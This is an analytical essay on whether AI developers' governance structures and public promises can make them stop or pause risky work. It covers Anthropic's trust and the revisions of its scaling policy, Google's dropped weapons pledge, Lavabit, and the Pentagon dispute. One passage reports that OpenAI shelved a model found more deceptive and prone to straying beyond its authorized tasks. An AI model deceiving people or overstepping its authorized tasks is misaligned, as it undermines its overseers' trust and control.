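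The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of the structure that comes closest to keeping investors' interests out, because its trustees hold no equity (Anthropic, 2026). They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

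The trust can't order Anthropic to stop anything. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to block company decisions, but it would presumably have to do so through the directors it elects. If the directors refused to close a project that the trustees thought should close, the trustees could replace them and hope the new directors acted in time.

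Even that depends on the trust filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October. The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of those seats had been empty since May, which left the trust without a majority. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela, the president, and a director chosen by investors. If the trust's three directors had voted to close and the other three had voted against, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie.

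The trust does have one right that would matter in a shutdown, which is to be notified before Anthropic takes certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. If the company planned to close and sell its weights to a less careful developer, the trustees would at least hear about it and could ask their directors to object.

The founders have more direct power. When Anthropic goes public, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will receive one share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects. The share has no economic value, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. It disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board.

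This shuts outside investors out of the decision, but the founders are investors too. Lichtenberg reports that each of them owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. Each founder's stake is therefore roughly 1.4%, worth about $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL says investors expect. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave around $4 billion apiece. They may well be willing to lose it, but a firewall is supposed to work without relying on that willingness.

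The founders' vote would matter most if Anthropic wanted to close for good. The board could end a training run by itself, but under Delaware law it normally needs a shareholder vote to dissolve the company. The founders could supply the majority even if other investors disagreed. If most of the founders couldn't agree on how to vote, their votes would follow those of the ordinary shares, so public investors could decide whether to close the company.

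The rules may also change. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, examined an earlier version of the structure, under which a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust and remove its directors. They approved of this power, which they called a kill switch, and predicted in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that it would deter the trustees from "doing too much". Closing a profitable project would be the clearest case of this, so the kill switch reassures investors but also makes a promise to shut down less believable.

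Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees will receive a special class of stock that votes only on certain matters and has no economic value. This is better than leaving the power with outside investors, but it gives the final decision to people whose jobs and savings depend on the company.

| Structure | Who can order a stop? | Who can remove them? | Who can change the rules? |
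|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Only the board itself | The nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | Management, the company's board or, for releases, the foundation's safety committee | The foundation's board | OpenAI, within its agreements with two attorneys general |
| Anthropic, as its filing proposes | Management or the board | The trust, for most directors, and the founders, for the rest | Founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |

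### Having nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, then signed the employees' letter calling for his return. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would make only one product, a safe superintelligence. The company claimed its business model meant safety was "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

A developer with no products faces no pressure from customers or sales targets, but it still needs money. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 and a reported $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. People who buy shares at that price expect enormous revenue eventually, so the business model only postpones commercial pressure. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive who left to start a company, appointed guardians with the power to overrule investors.

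In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, and Meta hired his co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead. That November, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, and that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change. His main reason, that people need to see powerful AI to understand it, is a respectable safety argument. But gradual releases would also bring customers, and with them the pressures the company had set out to avoid.

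### Foundations and an ice cream maker

Companies outside AI have used similar structures for much longer. In Denmark, foundations control several large companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. Founders who choose this kind of owner may already be more cautious, so foundation ownership may not explain all of these differences.

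These results are encouraging for a developer that wants to resist short-term pressure, because a company with little debt can afford a long pause. They are much less encouraging for one that promises to close, because many of these foundations exist partly to keep their companies going. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen also found that Danish companies tended to be more profitable when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers, seemingly because distance helped the board concentrate on profit. Trustees who own no shares may therefore still behave like ordinary owners unless someone gives them a different goal.

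When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board acted on that mission by announcing, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months, though the dispute may not have caused all of that.

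In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, including in the territories Israel controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They make a similar argument about OpenAI in 2023, where the directors who worried about Altman lost their seats while he stayed on.

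Both boards lost, but for different reasons. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but backed down because the staff could leave. Ben & Jerry's board refused to renew a license, and the owner found a way to grant one anyway. An AI developer could fail in either way. Its board might order a project to close, only for the researchers to restart it elsewhere, or its parent company might sell the weights to someone who wanted to continue.

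Three companies are also very few to generalize from. Fried and Reiter count only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic as for-profit businesses that have appointed guardians who can override investors. Anthropic's guardians have not faced a comparable crisis.

### When staff and money can leave

The main criticism of firewalls is that a board's legal power to stop a project achieves little if the staff, hardware and money can go elsewhere. The researchers know how to build the next model, and a rival can offer them jobs within hours. Chips and data centers often belong to suppliers, who will rent them to someone else. Investors can refuse further funding. A board that closes the project may be left with a legal entity, some model weights and a large debt.

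Anthropic's contracts show how suppliers can apply pressure without having a vote. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic kept the targets secret, so outsiders can't tell how long a halt would have to last before it put that money at risk. The chip maker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent for its equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, it would owe almost $4 billion more after a year, whether or not it was training models.

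*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts the company's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. The trustees needn't worry about their own wealth, but they and the directors they choose can't ignore bills that large.

Anthropic's structure also does little to keep employees from leaving. Rijo notes that employees lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor. Since that stock has no economic value, few people would reject a competitor's generous offer just to keep it.

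Defenders of these structures can reply that they change many decisions less drastic than shutting down. Nonprofits seem to weaken the profit motive in everyday decisions. SIOE, a society for economists who study institutions, cites Ballou and Weisbrod's research on hospitals as evidence that nonprofit chief executives have much weaker incentives in their pay contracts than for-profit ones do. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company, the two attorneys general would have had far less say in its restructuring, and it might not have kept the nonprofit in control or accepted the new safety rules.

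Guardians can also influence a company without using their strongest power. Executives who know that a board could dismiss them may consult it earlier, drop a risky plan or agree to another month of testing. Fried accepts that Anthropic's guardians can push the company in a certain direction, but thinks "they can't go too far". He sees the extra consultation as a drawback because it slows decisions in a fast-moving business, though people who want AI companies to be more careful may see that as an advantage.

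This reply is convincing for modest sacrifices but much less so for closure. A delay of a few weeks gives employees little reason to leave and suppliers little reason to worry. The more people stand to lose from a decision, the harder they will try to escape or reverse it, and closure brings the largest losses. A firewall can remove the personal gain of the people who decide, but it doesn't reduce what everyone else stands to lose.

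A developer could make its guardians' power harder to get around. It could give them control of the model weights, so that neither managers nor a parent company could transfer the weights without their permission. It could refuse to license its technology on terms that would let an investor continue the work alone, as Microsoft said it could in 2023. It could also negotiate the right to suspend payments for computing power if the guardians ordered a halt. Suppliers would surely charge more for such a contract, and the developer would have to sign it while it could still choose another supplier.

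## Promises withdrawn as the stakes rose

Anthropic made the AI industry's best-known promise to pause in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. Anthropic had stated no penalty for breaking the promise, and its board could rewrite the promise after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google had dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons a year before Anthropic's withdrawal. People who doubt that AI companies will keep expensive promises can point to both cases.

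### The promise of 2023 and its first revisions

In the first RSP, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more dangerous. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to define them later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the central promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

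The original escape clause was narrow. As GovAI describes it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described it as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The new version also widened the escape clause, which no longer required an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and was putting the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

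In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. That is probably true, but the promise had protected against reaching a dangerous level with no agreed rule for what to do.

Version 2.2, in May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the few employees who could steal one added little to that risk. The reasoning is respectable, but Anthropic lowered the standard in the same month that it first had to meet the standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy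 as "a public commitment".

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model crossed it, the company would have to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped that threshold.

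### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. For models that greatly speed up AI research, for example, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said it would promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own list is more modest and includes keeping its ASL-3 protections.

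Anthropic changed its starting point for future safeguards. It used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI points out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress in public. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. It says it will admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It could therefore report a significant risk and still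 go ahead.

Readers noticed that the new policy seemed to contain little about pausing in other circumstances. In version 3.1, published that April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". Any company has that freedom, so the clarification did not commit Anthropic to pausing.

By July, three more versions had come out, and none restored the promise. The last, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of the material. But employees are among the few people who could notice that a public report was misleading, and fewer of them may now see the full version.

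### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, was not at Anthropic when it adopted the first RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, and he defends it without much regret.

He thinks a rigid promise makes it harder for the company to do wrong later only if the people who write it predict the future well. If they predict badly, it makes it harder to do right, or requires a huge sacrifice for a small gain in safety and turns people against safety rules in general. He believes the people who designed these policies in 2023, himself included, expected too much from tests of dangerous capabilities and from governments.

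Karnofsky's clearest example is security. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most dangerous models from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organization, which describes RAND's highest security standard as "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could get close to that standard only by pausing, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He thought a unilateral pause like this would do more harm than good.

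He also argues that unreachable goals waste effort. While Anthropic was preparing for ASL-3, its staff had difficult but achievable targets, and they built much better defenses against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The work required many departments to cooperate, and Karnofsky doubts it would have happened without the RSP. But the targets for ASL-4 were so remote that staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline didn't come soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he would go faster trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world record.

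In his view, even the successful push had a drawback. Staff concentrated on a few prominent measures, such as limits on how quickly data could leave the company's systems, and may have neglected duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

Karnofsky's last argument is that a company that cares little about safety might adopt a promise to look good, but would abandon it as soon as it became expensive. He doesn't believe that any leading AI company will slow down much on its own because of a policy like this, so he sees little to lose if they admit it.

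These arguments are stronger against a badly written promise than against promising to stop. Safety may not be achievable, so a developer whose roadmap sets "ambitious but achievable" goals could meet all of them while its models remained far too dangerous. A promise to stop is meant for the situation in which the developer can't make its models safe enough.

The argument about uncaring companies also depends on there being no penalty for breaking the promise. A company that made the promise for show would drop it if doing so carried little penalty, but a heavy penalty might lead the company to keep the promise or never make it. Karnofsky's objection is therefore as much a reason to attach a penalty as to give up on promises.

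In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find them. It gave itself until January 1, 2027, and had only moderate confidence of succeeding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished on October 6. This is encouraging about motivation, since staff can evidently work hard toward a public goal without the threat of a shutdown, at least when reaching the goal doesn't require giving up a model.

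### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The dispute over version 3.0 mixes up three questions: whether Anthropic broke a promise, whether changing course was wise, and what the episode shows about other promises. Someone can consistently think that the company broke its word and was right to do so.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Semafor reported that a member of Anthropic's board later defended the new policy by saying they preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

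After version 3.0 of the RSP came out, Habryka cited an older LessWrong exchange as his main example of staff presenting the policy as binding. A commenter had complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted them, and said the commenter obviously hadn't read the policy.

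Hubinger replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Habryka had misread him. He said he had been answering a claim about the policy's text, which did state when Anthropic would pause, and had not said that the company would never change that text. He added that he had always tied the value of these policies to their becoming law, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

Habryka answered with an analogy in which a LessWrong user asks him whether the site might share private messages, and he indignantly replies that the privacy policy rules it out. A week later he amends the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and sends the messages to strangers. He could truthfully say he had only described the policy as it then stood, but the user would still feel cheated.

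Hubinger is right about the text, but Habryka has the stronger argument about when Anthropic would *actually* pause, which is what the commenter had asked. A list of conditions answers that only if the company will stick to it. Hubinger seems to have expected the policy to hold, since he thought there was a substantial chance that it would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether a pause would happen, with no exception for Anthropic changing its policy. According to Mowshowitz, the market's estimate was near zero by April 2026.

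Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks Habryka took Hubinger's comment out of context but concedes the larger complaint. He says he and many colleagues made the commitments sound far more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a ruler who can repeal a law at will isn't subject to it, because "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Normally, only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. By that standard, the RSP was closer to a public resolution than to a promise, because Anthropic could release itself.

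But people can turn a resolution into a promise by encouraging others to rely on it, and some did rely on this one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments might have considered tougher laws. Thomas accepts that the policy helped somewhat with recruitment, though he thinks talk of not advancing the frontier of AI mattered more. He disputes the point about laws, because the company had hoped its promises would become a model for regulation.

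Habryka says that when he told people China could steal the weights of any powerful American model, some replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so prevention must be possible. He thinks they would have planned differently if they had known how unrealistic the commitment was.

The timing makes the complaint stronger. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Karnofsky was pushing for it a month later, yet the company repeated its public commitment that May. This wasn't necessarily dishonest, since the board didn't approve the new version until shortly before it came out. But anyone deciding whether to take a job at Anthropic in 2025 would have wanted to know about these discussions.

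Anthropic also didn't use the escape clause it had written. Version 2 let the company lower its safeguards only if a rival was crossing a threshold without equivalent ones. In version 3.0, Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared, with careless developers racing ahead of careful ones, "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first, which the old clause would not have excused.

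Anthropic complied with the text of its policy, which had always allowed revisions, but it broke the promise that several employees had made on its behalf. GovAI says, more mildly, that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression.

### Was the change wise?

The critics agree with Anthropic more than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would like the company to stop building more capable models, but thinks it would be odd to stop because of the RSP. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants the company to pause purely because it once said it would. He also thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the policy later.

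Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were fairly hostile to version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which might leave it far behind. It could keep the promise and rely on the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency instead. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

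Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could instead have promised a minimum level of staff or money for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Either commitment would have been a fairly small burden and much easier to keep than a promise of an open-ended pause. Anthropic could also have kept a promise to pause for a fixed period, such as three months, when it reached a threshold.

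Changing a promise in response to new evidence isn't time inconsistency, so it matters how much Anthropic had learned since 2023. It had discovered that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the US government had become less interested in regulation. But other reasons for changing its promise were old. Everyone knew in 2023 that rivals might not pause, which is why the first policy had an escape clause. Habryka says he repeatedly warned Anthropic's staff that they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers, and that they told him he didn't know enough about security.

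The company also had more to lose by 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This could be an honest judgment about safety, or a commercial motive sincerely mistaken for one. Outsiders can't tell which, and people inside the company may not be able to either.

The change has costs even if it was right. Chris Painter of METR worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm. GovAI feared that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would weaken theirs without offering anything in return. Williams and Freund thought that a company blaming a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since gone further in that direction by publishing proposed principles for AI legislation in November 2026.

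Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that his pessimism had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On November 30, 2026, the company announced the six-week delay to its next model. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

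This is evidence that a company can pause without having promised to. But six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, and investors don't seem to have minded. The main news in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, was that Anthropic's shares had jumped. A pause that raises the share price is weak evidence of what the company would do if pausing threatened to ruin it.

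### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's promise was simpler, and it was a moral constraint. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested Project Maven, in which the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms.

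In February 2025 Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a company blog post. They described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead in AI. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that would support national security, among other things. In place of the list, Google promised appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

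Like Anthropic, Google pointed to less scrupulous competitors, but this argument fits Google's promise less well. Anthropic had promised to pause to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so it mattered whether pausing while competitors continued would reduce that risk. Someone who refuses to build weapons because building them is wrong has no reason to change their mind when a rival builds them. If Google's refusal depended on what other countries did, it was never a constraint in Nozick's sense.

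Google's stated reasons are consistent with a change in its moral view, but also with wanting defense contracts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many people who had disliked military work came to think that democracies needed better weapons, and Google may have too. But it didn't explain why weapons in particular had become acceptable.

The two companies also withdrew their promises in different ways. Anthropic loosened its safety constraint over several versions before giving up the promise behind it, and published long explanations and a partial replacement. Google deleted its moral constraint in a single update. A company can weaken a safety policy section by section and keep it recognizable, but it can't partly refuse to build weapons.

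Pressure from employees had been the main reason for Google's pledge, and their influence may have declined. In 2024 the company fired dozens of workers after protests against a cloud-computing contract with Israel. If executives had kept the pledge partly because they feared another employee revolt, that reason was weaker by 2025.

### What the withdrawals show about stronger promises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, says that as far as he can recall, every AI company that promised to do something safe and expensive later has broken its promise when the time came. The one exception he allows is Hassabis, who he says turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google in return for the promise of an ethics board. He says Google then failed to keep its side of the deal.

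Mowshowitz's tally relies on memory, and people remember broken promises better than kept ones. It also leaves out sacrifices that companies make on the spot, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. He credits Anthropic for that refusal, and has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to do so later.

Still, the record does support the narrower conclusion that Anthropic and Google acted as the earlier model predicts. Each company wrote its own promise, decided for itself whether to keep it, and could change it at any time. Withdrawing it brought mainly criticism, so the penalty *P* was close to zero.

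The failure of two promises with almost no penalty can't show that a promise with a large penalty would fail too. Suppose someone gives even odds that a promise with a large penalty would hold, and thinks that a promise with almost no penalty fails nine times in ten, whether or not stronger promises work. The chance that two such weak promises both fail is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, in either case, so seeing both fail should leave the odds even.

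Still, if the withdrawals show that developers are under more pressure than people thought, an effective penalty would have to be larger than people thought. The withdrawals also suggest that developers will be reluctant to accept one. A company that regrets a promise with almost no penalty is unlikely to volunteer for one with a large penalty, and Karnofsky's account gives the company's rivals a well-argued reason to refuse.

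Both companies changed their promises before those promises applied, rather than waiting and then openly breaking them. SB 53 also allows this. A penalty for breaking a promise is therefore of little use unless withdrawing the promise also carries a penalty, needs the consent of someone outside the company, or takes effect only after a long notice period.

The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested would have made a difference here. If Anthropic had given notice in February 2025, when Karnofsky began arguing for the change, the old policy would have stayed in force until February 2027. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met a threshold very similar to the one in the old policy. A model that crossed the old threshold would have required security that Karnofsky thought the company could not provide without pausing. By Anthropic's own account of its progress, the promise would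 probably have become relevant before it expired.

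## Developers that closed, refused or delayed

If a company withdraws a promise early, we don't see what it would do when keeping a constraint hurt its business. Better evidence comes from people who closed a service, refused a customer or held back a model. No leading AI company has closed rather than weaken a constraint, so the clearest example of closing is an email service.

### Lavabit

Ladar Levison owned Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 a federal court ordered him to let the FBI record whom one customer, Edward Snowden, was writing to, and when. Snowden had just leaked secret documents about US surveillance. Because Lavabit encrypted its traffic, the FBI also demanded its private keys, which protected every other customer too.

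Levison tried other responses before closing Lavabit. He had obeyed earlier orders about single accounts, and he offered to collect Snowden's records himself for $3,500. Prosecutors rejected the offer. When the judge ordered him to hand over Lavabit's encryption keys, he printed them on 11 pages in tiny type. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He supplied one after two days, and on August 8 he shut the service down.

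The FBI then had the keys, but the service no longer carried any mail. Closing protected everyone's future messages, though the keys might still have decrypted earlier traffic if the FBI had recorded it. Customers lost their accounts without warning, and Levison gave up a business he had spent almost ten years building. He later said a prosecutor had suggested that closing might itself have violated the court's order. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling against him in 2014. He reopened Lavabit in 2017 with a new design meant to keep even the company from reading its customers' mail.

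Hours after Lavabit closed, Silent Circle, which sold encrypted calls and messages, shut its own email service, although no government had yet asked it for anything. The company gave no notice and destroyed the stored mail so that it would have nothing to hand over. It kept its other products, so it lost much less by closing the service than Levison did by closing Lavabit.

Neither company had promised to close. Levison could act quickly because he had no outside investors to persuade, and closing worked because the FBI's keys were useless without the service. But an AI model's weights still work after the company that made them closes.

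### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on military use is probably the most expensive stand an AI company has taken. Its terms for military customers had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War accepted those terms for two years. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

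On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier, publicly refused on February 26. On February 27, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

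Refusing therefore became much more expensive. Anthropic had at first stood to lose an agreement worth at most about $100 million a year, but it now feared losing several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted it to express concern, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic still didn't give in, which is evidence against the view that AI companies always drop their constraints when the stakes rise. But its annual revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion, so it could expect to survive even a loss of several billion. A court order on March 26 then blocked the government's measures and limited the damage.

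The courts have since disagreed. Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that Hegseth made two designations under different laws, which different courts review. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on August 27. She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. She noted that the department kept negotiating after the formal designation, with one official writing, "I think we are very close here".

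An appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority thought it was Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of a new technology and found no breach of the Constitution. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it.

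Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the request was still pending and the second designation remained in place.

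Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a military contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

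No earlier promise required Anthropic to refuse. The two limits were terms it set for its customers, and it had just given up most of the others. That same week, it had also withdrawn its promise to pause. The refusal has no end date, but it may not be absolute. The official who negotiated for the department said Anthropic had been willing to consider exceptions to one of the limits if officials called to ask permission at the time.

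Anthropic told the department that Claude couldn't yet be trusted to carry out autonomous warfare. Its ban on autonomous weapons is therefore partly a safety constraint as well as a moral one, and Anthropic could drop it without changing its principles if models improved enough. Anthropic's objection to surveillance would be harder to remove, because it also argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible.

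### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

The decision ended the planned release of one model but barely interrupted OpenAI's business. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about a month after it had planned to have a new flagship out. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second among all models. OpenAI hasn't said how much revenue it lost, or how much of the work on the shelved model went into the next one.

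OpenAI seems to have acted on internal standards rather than a public promise to stop. Its Preparedness Framework mostly ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, while GPT-6.1 Astra's reported problem was its behavior. It is encouraging that a company would discard a nearly finished product for this reason, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to do so. It could expect to sell a better-behaved replacement within weeks, and a deceptive model that strays from its instructions is a bad product.

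### Anthropic's six-week delay

News accounts of Anthropic's announcement on November 30, 2026, differed on what the company had paused. The headline of Nolan's article referred to the release of the next model, while the text referred to training. Eadicicco described a pause in releases, and Johnson treated pausing training and pausing releases as one decision.

Amodei's essay describes separate delays at Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage, which says that the company had moved pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, "from November to January". The six weeks apply only to pretraining. In another passage, which Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers, the systems that detect misuse. The company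 had separately limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

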